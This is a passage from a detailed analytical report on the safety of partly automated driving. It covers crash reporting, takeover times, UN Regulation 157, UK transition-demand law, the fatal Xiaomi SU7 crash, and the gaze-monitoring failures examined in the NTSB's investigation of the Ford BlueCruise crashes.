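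Comparing only motorway miles would remove most of the effect of road type, but not all of it. Drivers may switch the system off when traffic gets difficult, which leaves manual driving with the most dangerous miles. In the later study of Super Cruise, cars made 54 to 75 per cent fewer lane changes per mile with the system on. The system may encourage calmer driving, or people may switch it off when they want to weave through traffic.

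University of Michigan researchers used a better approach in a study with GM. They compared crashes that a safety feature might prevent with control crashes that it could not affect. If a car has fewer of both, the reason is probably its drivers or roads rather than the feature. A separate comparison of Super Cruise cars with similarly equipped cars without it, using police reports from 12 states, found no evidence of a difference in the relevant crashes.

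IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same places. The taxis had 68 per cent fewer crashes overall, but the difference ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. These cars had no driver as a backup, so the comparison doesn't measure how well people supervise a Level 2 system.

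### Tesla's 2,439 crash reports

NHTSA requires carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total, according to the NTSB. Nine carmakers filed fewer than ten each. These counts alone are not enough to conclude that Tesla's system is far more dangerous than other carmakers' systems.

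The difference also reflects how each company finds out about crashes. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its reported crashes through telematics, the data that cars send back to their manufacturer. At most two of Ford's 35 reports came from that source. Excluding telematics reports leaves Tesla with about 415, close to the roughly 430 from all the other carmakers combined. Tesla would have learned of some of the excluded crashes in other ways, so without telematics it would still have reported more than 415.

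The NTSB accepts that differences between the systems may explain some of the gap, but considers the gap too large for that to be the only reason. More than half of the 2023 models from nine major carmakers, not including Tesla, had the equipment for Level 2 driving, so a carmaker with only a few reports has probably missed some crashes. The current arrangement also discourages companies from building thorough detection systems, because a company that builds one will appear to have a worse safety record than one that waits for customers to complain.

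In 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars capable of Level 2 driving to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes automatically. In 2017, it had recommended that manufacturers report the miles driven with these systems on, as well as the crashes. Calculating a crash rate from 2,439 crashes requires the miles driven, and the rate would still need adjusting for the type of road.

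Complete data on crashes and miles would still give only the left-hand side of the formula. Manufacturers would also have to count the failures that drivers caught to work out what share drivers miss.

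## Takeover requests and the time they leave

Drivers of Level 3 cars may look away from the road, but they must respond when the car issues a takeover request. Their time budget is the time from the request until the system can no longer handle the situation or the car reaches the hazard. Most experiments measure how soon the driver first uses the controls, but people can start steering well before they understand what is happening on the road.

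### From the alert to normal driving

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h while its driver reads messages on a phone, and the system detects roadworks it cannot handle. It sounds an alert and shows a message. The driver has to notice the alert, look up, put the phone down and grip the wheel. They must also find the roadworks, check the next lane, choose between braking and changing lanes, and act. These steps overlap, and many drivers will have their hands on the wheel before they understand what is wrong.

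Researchers disagree about which step ends the takeover. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two conventions. Some researchers count the takeover as complete when the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Liang and colleagues prefer the second convention because gripping the wheel is closer to a reflex and takes about as long in an easy situation as in a hard one.

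Even a deliberate input is weak evidence that the driver is back to normal. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to watch the road ahead as much as in manual driving. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 540 metres in that time, and the driver may be steering it for most of the way.

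### How long drivers take

In a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019), mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when the alert combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

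Liang and colleagues also collected results from individual experiments, including these:

| Driver and situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a video, urgent, light traffic | 1.97 s | 0.95 s |
| Younger, no other task, urgent, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Younger, no other task, urgent, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Younger, reading, not urgent, light traffic | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
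| Older, reading, not urgent, light traffic | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

The people watching a video responded faster than people doing nothing, but the two groups were in different experiments with different alerts, so the result is not evidence that watching a video helps. It does show that a single average response time is of little use to a designer.

An average takeover time also doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues and Eriksson and Stanton (2017) both found that takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. Nobody can respond much faster than half a second, but a few people take several times the average.

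The older readers in the table took 4.33 seconds on average to use the controls, and experiments commonly give drivers 7 seconds. But if these readers' times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long slow tail, about one in 12 of them would not have used the controls within 7 seconds. With 10 seconds, the figure would be about one in 80.

Drivers also need time after their first input. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers needed at least four seconds left after taking over to keep collisions below a preset rate. If the older readers needed the same margin, they would have to act within the first six seconds of a 10-second budget, and about one in six would be too late. These fractions are only illustrative, since the readers were in no hurry and would probably have responded faster to an urgent alert.

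Researchers have recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for takeover requests. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times in those studies from the recommended budgets. On average, drivers made their first input after 2.65 seconds and had 6 seconds left, so most of a recommended budget is for what the driver does after taking over. Eriksson and Stanton reported that 7 seconds might not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers.

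Drivers use part of any extra time they get. In an experiment at 120 km/h, the mean takeover time was 2.10 seconds when drivers had 5 seconds to take over and 2.89 seconds when they had 7. A designer therefore can't assume that a mean measured under one deadline will hold under another.

Liang and colleagues argue that a takeover request can also leave too much time, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm. They expect outcomes to improve as drivers get more time and then to get slowly worse, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15.

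### Simulators and real roads

Most of this evidence comes from driving simulators, and takeovers in real cars have tended to be faster. Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues put the average at 1.14 seconds, less than half the meta-analysis figure. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road experiments in which drivers also responded faster than in simulators, and got faster over several rides.

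The manufacturers' figures probably come from trained test drivers, and on-road experiments tend to involve easier handovers because researchers cannot put members of the public in front of a real obstacle at motorway speed. These results therefore do not show that simulators exaggerate the problem.

Participants in road studies may also be unusually watchful. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a professional driver drove from behind a partition. The researchers told the assessors they could look away from the road when the simulated system was on, but the assessors generally kept watching. They stressed the need to check the surroundings immediately and understand what was causing the situation. However, they were experts on a single drive, and they were thinking aloud for a researcher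 in the next seat.

### What a car can foresee at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres every second, so a driver gets 10 seconds' notice only if the system knows about the problem 361 metres ahead. A map can provide that notice for a motorway exit, a tunnel or the end of the stretch where the system is allowed to operate, and for roadworks if someone has reported them. But the driver may get no such notice when a load has just fallen from a lorry or a sensor fails.

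Suppose the car's sensors can reliably recognise a stopped vehicle at 200 metres (an invented figure). At 130 km/h, the car would cover that distance in 5.5 seconds. If the system only alerts the driver, someone who takes 2.72 seconds to brake will have about 102 metres left. A car braking very hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 82 metres to stop from that speed, so this driver can just stop in time. Someone who takes 4.33 seconds will have only 44 metres left and will hit the stopped vehicle.

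The car could avoid the crash by braking as soon as it detects the stopped car. With firm but less violent braking, at 5 metres per second squared, it would stop in 130 metres without the driver's help. A takeover request is therefore a poor way to deal with a stopped car. It is better suited to the end of a motorway, where the system can keep driving safely until the driver is ready.

Liang and colleagues favour adaptive time budgets, in which the system predicts how long this driver will take in this situation and adds a buffer. That would work well for an exit on the map, because the car can issue the request earlier if the driver is reading. An adaptive budget can't extend the sensors' range beyond 200 metres, but the car could slow down, and at 80 km/h it would take 9 seconds to cover that distance.

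### UN Regulation 157, from request to stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk stop.

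If the driver doesn't respond to a request at 130 km/h and the car holds its speed while it waits, the sequence is:

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with sound or vibration, shuts off films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warnings stronger and adds one that the driver can feel | 144 m |
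| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimal risk stop and switches on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a halt, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared | 524 m |

The regulation treats 4 metres per second squared as the normal upper limit for braking during the stop. For a planned event, such as an exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. In this example, that means at least 524 metres ahead, although the car may slow down while it waits and so need less distance.

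The car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, however close the event is. The 10 seconds are therefore the shortest time the car must normally wait before it starts to stop, and drivers may reach a hazard sooner. The system must keep driving during the wait, which protects them. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates, and it must brake hard or swerve if a collision is imminent.

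A severe failure, such as a burst tyre or a failed power supply, is an exception. The car may then begin stopping immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it may no longer meet all the requirements. These rules don't help with an obstacle that the system never detects.

Inagaki had warned that a Level 3 system might switch itself off after a set time, leaving nobody driving. Regulation 157 addresses this by letting a takeover request end only when the driver takes over or the car begins its stop. If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the system may hand over only after it confirms that they are attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking mainly at the road. The driver can also take over by steering, or by braking while holding the wheel.

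The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. After the handover, the car must not switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls the speed. It may withdraw its steering support gradually, and it must leave emergency braking on. These rules should prevent some of the confusion that led Tesla drivers to switch off the steering without realising it.

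The car must also check that the driver is available before a takeover is needed. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the past 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver immediately, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

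A driver who dozes off just after a successful check could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, sleep through the warning for 15 and fail to respond to the takeover request for another 10. The car could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or almost 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before it began to stop. This delay is tolerable only because the system is still driving.

Once the car has stopped, its hazard lights stay on and it will not move off without the driver. The driver can't use the system again until they have restarted the engine.

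### Predicting how a takeover will go

A car that could tell which drivers were likely to struggle could warn them sooner or help them more. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the first few seconds after the driver takes control. They put 41 people aged 20 to 35 in a simulator at 100 km/h, with roadworks blocking the lane ahead, and gave them 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds' notice to take over. Between requests, they watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book.

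Each driver did 32 takeovers. Sun and colleagues' figures imply collisions in about 350 of the 1,312 takeovers, more than a quarter. The simulated traffic was dense, and pressing the brake switched off the automation immediately, so this does not estimate the crash rate on real roads. But the drivers were young and rested and knew that requests were coming, and many still crashed after taking over.

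The researchers built a computer model of a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that loom up quickly and acts after a delay. The model adjusts these tendencies to match the real driver's last half-second of driving, then simulates the next three seconds. In a sample of 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, it predicted the collision at least one second ahead in 80.5 per cent of cases. A simple calculation that assumed every vehicle would hold its speed and direction did so in 19.5 per cent.

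One second is too short for another alert to do much good, but a car could use it to brake or correct the steering. The rate of false alarms would first have to be low, because a car that overrides a driver who is coping could cause a crash. The 80.5 per cent figure comes only from takeovers that ended in collisions, so it does not measure how often the model would raise false alarms in the others.

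Watching the driver may not be enough to predict how a takeover will go. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, measured heart rate, sweating and brain activity in a simulator while drivers dealt with either a pedestrian or the scene of a crash. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than whether the driver was holding a conversation or doing a memory task. Manoeuvres around the pedestrian took longer and varied more. If this holds on real roads, then to allow enough time, a car must also judge how difficult the scene is, but it issues many of its requests because it can't interpret the scene well.

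### The driver's immunity under UK law

The length of the time budget can also decide whether a driver has committed a crime. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the request a "transition demand" and the time that follows it the "transition period". It sets no number of seconds. Instead, ministers must set requirements designed to secure, as far as they consider reasonably practicable, that:

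- anyone who might legally be in charge of the vehicle can perceive the demand, including disabled people
- the period is long enough for the person to prepare and take control
- the vehicle keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime
- it gives another signal when the period ends
- it deals safely with the situation if the person has not taken over.

While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, that person is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives. If it speeds through roadworks during the transition period, they are not guilty of speeding. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a review by the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, explains that the Act requires each authorised vehicle to have another body responsible for how it drives. The immunity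 does not cover the person's own condition, so they can still be charged with being drunk in charge of the car.

The immunity ends with the transition period, even if the person hasn't touched the wheel. After that, it covers only offences that result from the vehicle failing to deal safely with the lack of a response. A slow driver could therefore become liable for a car they are not yet controlling, so it is important that regulators do not base the period on an average takeover time.

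The Act also covers bad handovers. Suppose the car hands back control while going much too fast for a bend, and the driver brakes but still leaves the road. The driver keeps immunity for what the car did, as long as their own driving after the handover met the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A court might well count the few seconds they had to react as part of those circumstances.

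Drivers who rely on the immunity must prove that the system was driving and that the transition period had not ended. This will be hard without the car's own records. If they argue that the car failed to deal safely with their lack of response, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove that argument beyond reasonable doubt.

The new immunity for drivers depends on the definition of a user-in-charge, which did not take effect when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law. In May 2026, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* still described an earlier scheme, under which the government lists the vehicles that count as self-driving. The immunity therefore may not protect drivers yet.

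### The Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui, China, and three students died, according to AFP (2025). The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a supervised system, so its last alert was not a Level 3 takeover request and Regulation 157 did not apply. But the crash shows what can happen when a driver depends on a very late alert.

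Xiaomi released a log, which Shine and Gizmochina (2025) published:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Obstacle alert; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31 per cent of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers slightly right and presses the pedal 38 per cent of the way |
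| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The driver had about two to four seconds between the alert and the impact. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts the time at no more than three seconds, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* allows for up to four.

The driver responded in about a second, which would have counted as a fast takeover in an experiment. The average response to an imminent alert is 2.3 seconds, according to NHTSA figures cited by TechNode. But the wheel turned sharply left and then back to the right, and the driver never pressed the brake pedal even halfway in the recorded inputs.

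Harder braking might not have stopped the car in time. Judging by the car's speed, the barrier was between 60 and 120 metres away when the alert sounded. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes as hard as possible needs about 97 metres to stop from 116 km/h. The log's times are too coarse to show whether the car had that much room, and they come from the company whose system was driving. A driver who had been watching the road might have noticed the roadworks before the alert.

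Chinese regulators responded to the crash by finalising stricter safety rules for driver assistance, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025). Louder or clearer alerts alone would probably not have saved the students, because a car travelling at 116 km/h that first detects a barrier 100 metres ahead can give the driver only about three seconds' notice. To give more, the car has to detect the barrier sooner or approach roadworks more slowly.

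## Checking whether the driver is paying attention

Carmakers try to keep Level 2 drivers watching the road with driver monitoring systems, which use steering input, head position or gaze to infer whether the driver is attentive. Designers therefore don't have to rely entirely on the assumption that the driver is paying attention. But the systems measure only what the driver's hands or eyes are doing, and they can classify a driver who has hardly looked at the road as attentive.

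### From the steering wheel to the eyes

The older method measures torque, the twisting force that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. In BlueCruise's hands-on mode, a warning appears after 15 seconds without any torque. Torque does not show where the driver is looking, and drivers can go a long time without the system detecting any. Before a Tesla crashed near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB. The Department for Transport's review found that torque sensors had shown limited success in monitoring engagement, and that several studies favoured cameras.

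Ford's camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. Software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze and assigns it to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen, the instrument panel, a side window or a footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for 5 seconds without a break, the system decides that they are distracted and starts a sequence of alerts:

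1. A message appears on the instrument panel and a chime sounds. A driver who is already looking at the instrument panel gets only the message at first, and the chime follows 3 seconds later.
2. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent, with a continuous sound and one that the driver can feel.
3. Finally, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't see the lane lines.

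The weak point was the alert timer, which a single 0.2-second reading of the driver's gaze on the windscreen was usually enough to reset on the cars that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. A driver could repeatedly look at the centre screen for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, spending 96 per cent of the trip looking at the screen without ever hearing an alert.

### The San Antonio driver's glances

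The San Antonio driver did something similar, probably without meaning to. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the centre screen for 4 seconds and the road for 1. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he turned back to the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the road restarted the timer, so the system gave no alert. It rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, although a photograph it took two seconds before the impact appears to show his left eye closed and his right eye only partly open.

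All three of his glances at the screen were shorter than 2 seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend for a single glance away from the road. His looks at the road were the bigger problem. The NTSB cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2019) in which half of the road scenes contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to spot hazards with 80 per cent accuracy, and older viewers about 0.45 seconds. But when Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) put hazards in only 1 per cent of scenes, people given a brief view of each scene missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time. Stopped cars on a quiet motorway at night are much rarer than the hazards in that experiment.

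Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has a stricter rule for repeated glances. As the NTSB describes it, the car must detect distraction once the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count, so none of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road would have reset it.

Applying the rule to the whole half-minute before the crash is harder, because Ford's module saved detailed glance data for only 5 seconds. The rest has to be inferred from the two alerts the driver received, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. Each alert means he had just looked away for at least 5 seconds, and possibly 8. The NTSB added these glances to the final 4 seconds, when he was looking at the screen, and concluded that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

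That total seems slightly too high for a 30-second period. If the first alert came 29 seconds before the crash, only one second of the glance that triggered it fell within the period. The documented time within the period is 10 to 13 seconds. The true figure could be higher, since he may also have taken shorter glances that triggered no alert.

Whether Euro NCAP's rule would have alerted him sooner depends on what he did in the seconds that nobody recorded. If he never looked at the road for 2 seconds at a stretch between the two alerts, the long glances away that triggered them would have brought the count to 10 seconds by Ford's second alert, and any shorter glances away in between would have brought it there earlier. If he did look at the road for 2 seconds, the count would have restarted from zero, and the record doesn't show whether or when it would have reached 10 seconds.

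Euro NCAP's separate rule for single long glances requires the car to respond after about 3 seconds instead of 5. Under that rule, the second alert would have come about 2 seconds earlier, or earlier still if Ford's chime came only after 8 seconds.

However, Ford's second alert came in time. The stopped Honda had been in view for about four seconds by then and was still some 270 metres away. The driver must have looked up, because otherwise the alerts would have escalated, but within about three seconds he was looking at the screen again. Euro NCAP's rule is an improvement because a quick look up would not have cleared his record, but it still would not have alerted him to the stopped car ahead.

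### The Philadelphia driver's phone

In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen for the full five seconds before the crash and classified her as attentive with high confidence. Investigators suspected she had been looking at a phone, so in November 2024 they tested whether the system could distinguish that from looking at the windscreen.

The investigators sat a man in a stationary car of the same model at a Ford facility. They adjusted the seat and steering column until the camera's live picture matched the photograph from the crash, and positioned his arms and hands as the crash driver's had been. He then looked at several markers and at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, while the investigators noted how the system classified his gaze.

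| Where he looked | How the system classified it |
|---|---|
| Markers low on the windscreen | Windscreen |
| Markers just below the windscreen | Instrument panel, with one exception |
| Top of the steering wheel, with no phone there | Instrument panel |
| Phone held upright | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways | Windscreen |

The exception was when he held the phone sideways and had to move his head to see past it. The system then switched between the two zones for one of the markers below the windscreen.

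The system could distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at the dashboard fairly well, but not from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight as the road. The camera looks back at the driver from the steering column and can't see what is between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone in a distracting way without receiving an alert.

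The test used one man, who was three inches taller than the driver, and could not show what was on her phone. Records show she was not calling or texting when she crashed, but the NTSB could not examine the phone for other uses. She had received an alert for looking away 26 seconds before the crash, and three seconds later the system recorded her eyes as back on the road. The NTSB believes she was probably holding the phone where she did to avoid further alerts. That is plausible, but people also hold phones at eye level because it is comfortable.

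### What a camera cannot see

Even a perfect gaze tracker would show only where the driver was looking. No camera can detect that a driver expects the car to act, so the drivers in the Volvo experiments who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it would have passed any gaze test.

A driver's gaze also doesn't show what else they are thinking about. Someone absorbed in a phone call through the car's speakers can keep their eyes on the road throughout. The Department for Transport's review describes a simulator study in which distracting sounds delayed drivers' takeovers and increased the risk of a collision.

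Ford designed its camera system to detect only distraction, so it could not have recognised that the Philadelphia driver was drunk. A separate feature detects drowsiness from variations in how the driver steers, so it stops working when BlueCruise takes over the steering and the driver has less to keep them awake.

Researchers have looked for more direct signs of attention. In another simulator study in the review, electrodes on the scalp picked up changes in drivers' brain responses as their attention declined. The researchers thought this could be more accurate than monitoring a car's speed or lane position. But few people would wear electrodes to drive to work, and the review also raises ethical questions about continuously monitoring someone's brain.

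For now, a sensible use of gaze is to identify drivers who are clearly not watching the road. A driver looking at a navigation screen almost certainly won't respond to a hazard in time, though even a driver who is looking at the road may not respond.

### Rules and ratings

Regulators and rating bodies have set different requirements for driver monitoring, and some apply even to cars without a Level 2 system.

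| Scheme | Where monitoring applies | What it asks for | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction-warning rule | Manual and Level 2 driving | A system that monitors gaze and warns a distracted driver | Yes, for new models since 2024 and all new vehicles since July 2026 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 driving | Monitoring of the driver's engagement, with escalating warnings | Yes, for approval under the regulation |
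| Euro NCAP | New cars it rates | Detection of long glances, repeated glances and phone use | No, but a car needs eye tracking for a top rating |
| IIHS | Level 2 driving | Accurate tracking, detection of a held phone, and resistance to tricks | No |

The EU rule applies to the most cars because it also covers drivers who never use automation. Euro NCAP describes patterns of inattention in more detail. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* says that repeated short glances away from the road gradually reduce a driver's awareness until the driver looks back "for long enough for them to fully assess the driving situation". The rules treat phone use as a form of this, in which the phone competes for the driver's attention.

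Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), updated in July, lets each manufacturer choose a threshold of between 3 and 4 seconds for a single long glance. At 120 km/h, a car reaches the 3-second threshold 33 metres earlier than the 4-second one, but the shorter threshold will produce more alerts.

Even Euro NCAP's rule for repeated glances allows a lot of inattention. A driver could look away for 2.8 seconds at a time, with 0.2-second looks at the road in between. Just before the time spent looking away reached 10 seconds in total, they could look at the road for 2 seconds and then start again. They could spend almost 80 per cent of the journey looking away without triggering either rule. They would still have to look at the road for 2 seconds about every 12 seconds, which Ford's timer did not require.

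The phone rule may also not cover what happened in Philadelphia. According to the NTSB, Euro NCAP asks cars to detect a phone held at the sides or upper sides of the steering wheel, below the driver's view through the windscreen. The Philadelphia driver appears to have held hers higher, in her line of sight to the road. A car could conceivably pass Euro NCAP's test and still classify a driver looking at a phone in that position as watching the road.

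Carmakers have a growing incentive to do well in these tests. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts used to earn up to 2 points in Euro NCAP's ratings, and that driver monitoring can earn up to 25 from 2026. Euro NCAP reorganised its scoring scheme at the same time, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving*, the protocol for grading motorway assistance systems, also assesses driver monitoring separately from how well the car controls its speed.

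In the United States, IIHS published its first ratings of Level 2 safeguards in March 2024, rating one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Besides driver monitoring, the ratings cover features such as how the car alerts drivers and whether they can use the automation with other safety features switched off. The NTSB notes that IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other carmakers' systems, but this is modest praise because IIHS rated most systems poor. The two organisations disagreed about some cars, so a buyer can't treat either rating as a settled measure of safety.

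### What the NTSB asked for

US federal law had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB finished its BlueCruise investigation. On 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) wrote to NHTSA recommending that it require every new car capable of Level 2 driving to have a monitoring system that can:

- warn the driver about short glances away that add up over a long period
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object, such as a phone, in the line of sight to it
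- time its alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible.

It recommended that Ford make the same changes in its new vehicles, and asked both for a response within 90 days. The first two items correspond directly to the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The recommendations don't specify a number of seconds, so a regulator or carmaker would still have to decide how long a driver may look away.

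The NTSB had asked for something similar in 2020, when it recommended that NHTSA work with SAE International on performance standards and then make them compulsory. NHTSA replied that it was continuing its research. In July 2025, NHTSA told NTSB investigators that SAE International had shown little interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to develop standards by itself. It presented early research results that November. The NTSB credited NHTSA for the research and replaced the 2020 recommendations with the new recommendation, but said that the agency had not yet made regulatory progress.

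NHTSA could start with a modest requirement before the research is done, for instance that a 0.2-second glance must not reset the timer. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because drivers might learn to ignore alerts if the required threshold produced constant false ones, and a standard is hard to change once carmakers have designed their cars around it. But the San Antonio record is enough to justify a modest requirement, and Europe already has rules that NHTSA could borrow from.

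A gaze standard would do little about drunk drivers. Congress required NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 on technology to prevent impaired driving, but the agency missed the deadline. It expected to finish analysing public comments on its initial notice by November 2026 and had given no date for a final rule. The NTSB repeated its recommendation that new cars detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving.

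### Do alerts change what drivers do?

Drivers respond to alerts immediately. In the minutes before the San Antonio crash, BlueCruise twice alerted the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he applied torque to it within two seconds each time. In the Volvo experiments, reminders also made drivers look ahead more. It is less clear whether alerts change drivers' habits.

The NTSB cites a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025) of people using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. Drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Some of those warnings may have been false, since a torque sensor can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel. But drivers who are warned that often may come to treat the warning as routine. They can take their hands off, wait for the reminder, nudge the wheel and go back to what they were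 doing.

Escalating alerts are supposed to prevent this, but Ford's sequence restarted whenever the driver looked up. Both of the San Antonio driver's alerts were therefore first-stage, even though they came only 21 seconds apart. A system that kept track of earlier alerts could have made the second one stronger.

Some carmakers go further and lock drivers out of the automation after repeated warnings, usually for the rest of the trip. This gives drivers who value the automation a reason to pay attention. A lockout would have helped in San Antonio only if the first alert or the driver's earlier behaviour had triggered it, because the second alert came just eight seconds before the crash. The car would also have to keep steering until the driver had looked up.

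Other features of the car may affect attention as much as the monitoring does. The NTSB cites a four-week trial by Reagan and colleagues (2025) in which drivers did considerably more distracting activities with a newer system, which could steer continuously for longer, than with an older one from the same carmaker. In a survey of owners of three makes of car, the share who felt comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent. Owners who felt more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving.

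The NTSB therefore considers it a stronger approach to design the automation so that drivers stay involved. One option is to let drivers adjust the steering with a light touch without switching the system off. This makes the car's lane keeping less precise but seems to keep drivers more engaged. It works only if they have to hold the wheel, so it rules out the hands-free driving that many buyers are paying for.

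### Annoyance, evasion and privacy

Drivers will resent a system that keeps interrupting them when they are driving safely. Someone checking mirrors and side roads at a busy junction may look away from the windscreen often, and a crude rule would count that as distraction. If the alerts are irritating enough, people will switch them off where they can.

Euro NCAP says its 2026 ratings focus on how reliable driver monitoring is and whether users accept it. Its test procedure includes an on-road evaluation, and Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the monitoring score if drivers have serious problems with the system. This gives carmakers a reason to reduce false alerts as well as missed ones.

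The annoyance objection is also weaker for Level 2 driving than for driving in general. The safety of hands-free steering depends on someone watching the road, and a driver who finds the alerts unbearable can steer for themselves. A strict threshold could therefore be reasonable during Level 2 driving even if it would be excessive during manual driving.

Some drivers have tried to cheat by hanging weights on the steering wheel to imitate the torque of a hand, and IIHS now tests whether this works. Cameras are harder to fool, though the phone test in Dearborn suggests that a driver can do it without special equipment if the phone is in the right place. A second camera mounted higher up might see the phone. No system will stop everyone, but most inattentive drivers are probably not trying to defeat the monitoring; the San Antonio driver, for example, was using the navigation screen Ford had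 installed.

The privacy objection is harder to dismiss, because the car has a camera pointed at the driver's face. The Department for Transport's review recommends that regulations protect drivers' personal data and address the possibility that the data could raise their insurance premiums. A car can check whether the driver is looking at the road without sending video anywhere, by analysing each image on board and deleting it immediately. Ford's module saves gaze data only after a trigger such as a crash or sudden braking.

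Ford collects some data remotely, including distraction alerts from a sample of cars. Drivers have to agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but they can opt out later without losing the feature. Asking for that consent separately would be fairer, because drivers could then try a feature they have paid for without accepting data collection.

However, deleting everything would make monitoring failures harder to discover. Ford's module kept one photograph of the Philadelphia driver, taken two seconds before the crash. Without it, investigators would have had five seconds of data indicating that she was watching the road.

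## Designs that stay safe when no one takes over

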